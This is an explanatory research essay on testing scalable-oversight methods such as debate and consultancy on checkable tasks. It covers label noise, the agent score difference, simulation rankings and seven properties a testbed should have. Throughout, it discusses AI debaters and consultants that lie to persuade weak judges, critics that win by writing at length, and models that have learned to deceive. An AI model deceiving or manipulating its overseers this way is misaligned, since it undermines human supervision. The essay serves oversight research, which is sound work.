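Arcadia Alignment started with checkable tasks because, if debate training "can't deliver uplift here, it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones". There is a good case for this, because a weak judge can check many things in a checkable task, such as whether an input makes a program fail. She can check fewer in a fuzzy task, and she may have mistaken beliefs that a dishonest debater can appeal to. A tenant who accepts a false claim about clause 9 of her lease with the clause in front of her is unlikely to do better at judging whether the flat is worth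 the rent.

Failing the crisp test is stronger evidence against a method if good methods rarely fail it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of proposed methods would work on fuzzy tasks, and that half of the rest pass the crisp test. The table gives the chance that a method works on fuzzy tasks after it passes or fails the test.

| Share of good methods that pass the crisp test | Chance after a failure | Chance after a pass |
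|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 45% |
| 60% | 26% | 34% |

A failure is nearly decisive evidence against a method if good methods almost always pass, but very weak evidence if 40% of them fail. Nobody knows how often good methods fail, but the experiments include several ways for that to happen.

A testbed is less useful for comparing methods when it is saturated, meaning that scores are already close to the maximum. On the MATH problems, every training method gave similar results when the judge was already almost perfect. Elasky and colleagues dropped several datasets, including ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, because their models already scored as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. They abandoned others, including BigCodeBench and APPS, because too many of the labels were wrong. Saturation and wrong labels make each other worse. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the models solve every problem,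 a perfect judge still appears to be wrong 5% of the time, and a critic could raise the judge's score only by persuading it to agree with the wrong labels.

Weak players can also make a sound protocol fail. Applying Arcadia's rule to the 2022 story experiments would have meant giving up on debate, but later experiments found that debate helped on questions from the same collection.

A design mistake can have the same effect. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, when judges learned only to say whether the first player's claim was right, that player mostly guessed at random. The judges' training loss fell steadily throughout, so the researchers could not have told from it that the game had failed.

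The version of a task with known answers can be harder than the fuzzy version. Marking only the final answer makes a judge's work harder, and this difficulty doesn't arise with a research proposal, which has no final answer to match. Prover-estimator debate may also be better suited to uncertain evidence than to proofs. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, students of the smallest teachers did better on language tasks than on chess puzzles, the reverse of what we would expect if less fuzzy tasks were easier. The language tasks had answer keys, though, so they were only somewhat fuzzier than chess.

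Arcadia applies the same reasoning again when it treats success under selection among samples as necessary for success in training. Its null result on strengthening the critic is a reason for caution, because the researchers suggest the questions may have been too easy or the selection too mild for a stronger critic to matter. Kenton and colleagues found that debate's main benefit appeared only during training, when the baseline began to get worse.

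An oversight method's failure on a task with a known answer is evidence that it will also fail on fuzzy tasks if the test left room for improvement, the critic had something to contribute, and the cause of the failure would also be present on the fuzzy task. One failure that meets all three conditions is critics winning by writing at length. A judge who is biased towards long arguments about algebra will probably have the same bias when reading a research proposal.

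### When a method succeeds on checkable tasks

In the invented example, passing even the better test raises a method's chance of success on fuzzy tasks only from 30% to 45%, because half of the bad methods pass too. A bad method can pass when the testbed provides something the real task lacks, such as verified quotes, or leaves out something the real task contains, such as a respected person's mistaken opinion. The successes of debate on hidden stories and of unsupervised methods on clean data mostly didn't carry over to other crisp tasks, which differ much less from the original tasks than fuzzy ones do.

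A success is better evidence if researchers know its cause and can look for the same cause elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate reached a higher peak than the baseline. They suspect that a reliable judge let the model learn mathematics for longer before it turned to learning persuasion. If so, a developer working on a fuzzy task could periodically have experts mark a sample of answers and check whether the judge's agreement with them falls. Experts can be wrong, but this check would be more informative than the mathematics result alone.

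### Measuring how much honesty pays

Protocols are also hard to compare across tasks because judge accuracy doesn't mean the same thing in each of them. In consultancy, it depends on how often the consultant is lying, which the experimenter usually decides. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. They call this the agent score difference:

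agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false).

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the AI's answer when the AI argues for the right answer, and p_false is the probability she gives it when the AI argues for a wrong one. The two needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29, so honesty works only slightly better than lying.

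Suppose there are only two possible answers. This judge then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the truth and 0.4 after hearing a lie. Her average probability for the right answer is 0.6 if the consultant lies half the time and 0.76 if it lies one time in ten. The judge looks much better in the second case, although neither she nor the protocol has changed, and the agent score difference is 0.29 in both.

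An extreme case is a judge who believes whatever the AI tells her. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. This judge would therefore be over 90% accurate, but her agent score difference would be log(1) − log(1) = 0, because the AI would gain as much by lying as by telling the truth.

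They tried the measure on 100 such problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version they used is based on squared errors and equals twice the gap between p_true and p_false.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between p_true and p_false |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
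| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

(A judge working alone has a score because an AI could still earn reward by agreeing with what she already believes.)

Debate beats consultancy by a wide margin here, but it beats no help at all by only seven to nine points. A single argument without questions did much less harm than consultancy, so the researchers conclude that talking to a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions from the AIs in the other protocols, so the conversation may not be the only cause.

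The choice of formula also matters. Suppose a harsh critic makes a judge more suspicious, so that p_true falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and p_false from 0.4 to 0.1. The logarithmic version rises from 0.81 to 1.10, while the squared-error version falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Two teams with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the critic had strengthened the incentive to be honest.

The measure also requires a known answer, and it relies on models that argue for a wrong answer when told to. A model that had learned to deceive might lie differently. Because the measure is an average, a protocol could score well and still reward a few disastrous lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work look at the worst cases.

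### How little a matching ranking proves

*Synthetic scalable oversight*, the proposal to train tiny agents in simulated networks of claims, suggests trusting a simulation if it ranks protocols in the same order as real debates do. With three protocols, a simulation that had nothing to do with real debates would still match one time in six. Suppose someone thinks a simulation has a 20% chance of being faithful, and that a faithful one would always match. After a match, the chance becomes

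0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6) = 60%.

That is a real improvement, but there is still a 40% chance that the match was luck. The match is even weaker evidence if the researchers revise the simulation until it matches, which they expect to do. If they tried six unrelated simulations, the chance that at least one would match by luck is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%.

Adding protocols to the comparison helps only if they perform differently. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the number of turns or having the debaters speak simultaneously, so the ranking of their four versions of debate is mostly noise. Some rankings are also too easy to predict. Almost any simulation would rank a protocol in which the judge hears both sides above one in which the judge hears a single side that is wrong half the time.

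A better test would fix the simulation first, then check whether it predicts results that played no part in building it. Reversals would be especially informative. For instance, a faithful simulation should predict that debate loses most of its advantage over a judge working alone once the judge can read the article. The same standard applies to testbeds that use real language models. If debate beats consultancy on two datasets, the reason may only be that consultancy is a weak baseline on both.

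### What a testbed needs

The eight groups of experiments suggest seven properties that a testbed should have before anyone relies on its results elsewhere.

1. The judge should be weak for the same reason as the real supervisor. Debate's success on hidden stories mostly didn't carry over to problems the judge could see. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues added another kind of weakness by giving some of the debaters a calculator and the judge none, which resembles a supervisor who can't run an agent's software. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, unlike a person overseeing a far more capable AI. Their set-up is more realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

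2. The baseline should be something a sensible developer might actually use. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a research talk, describes a story experiment in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong in half the sessions, such a judge is right only 50% of the time, so almost any protocol would beat it. Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge for this reason. The baseline should also get as much computing power as the protocol. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a second independent consultant didn't close the gap to debate on code. Arcadia gave its solver extra thinking time instead, and debate still came out ahead on programming problems and puzzles, though not on Lean proofs.

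3. The players should have had enough optimisation to find the judge's weaknesses. The image consultant looked excellent until it could search for misleading cells. A steady win rate doesn't prove that training is complete, because both players may still be changing. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of their solver against earlier and later versions of the critic. The solver stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%.

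4. The task should leave room to improve. Arcadia initially kept only questions that its solver got right between 5% and 60% of the time. Choosing questions this way could produce unrepresentative results, so the researchers repeated the test on randomly chosen questions that the solver sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and found broadly the same pattern.

5. At least some of the errors should be natural ones. CriticGPT's training made it more thorough than ChatGPT on inserted bugs but not on real ones. The wrong answers in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment came from a model with instructions to prefer conceptual mistakes, such as misreading "more" as "less", and to remove any wording that gave the mistake away. Those answers are harder to spot than careless slips, but they show what one model considers plausible and not how models usually go wrong.

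6. The data should contain something more noticeable than the truth. Unsupervised methods looked much safer before researchers added a professor's opinion to the prompt. Fuzzy tasks are full of similar distractions, including a confident style, a famous author and a conclusion the reader already likes.

7. Some questions should have no answer. Every method that Canavan and colleagues tested was overconfident about political opinions when mathematics problems were mixed in. Where a part of a research question still divides experts, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a good protocol should give neither side much of an advantage, so its agent score difference should be close to zero. A testbed that contains only answerable questions would reward a judge for always taking a side.

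None of the eight has all of these properties, and some are hard to combine. Harder tasks leave more room to improve but tend to have less reliable labels, and someone has to find natural errors before using them to score a judge.

DeepMind's debate training comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its judge sees the whole problem, both players train, there is room to improve, and the solver makes its own mistakes. It lacks misleading cues and unanswerable questions, but the researchers could easily add misleading cues by attaching a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer to some of the problems. The critic could then cite the professor against a correct solution, and the researchers could still use the answer key to count how often the judge wrongly sided with the professor.
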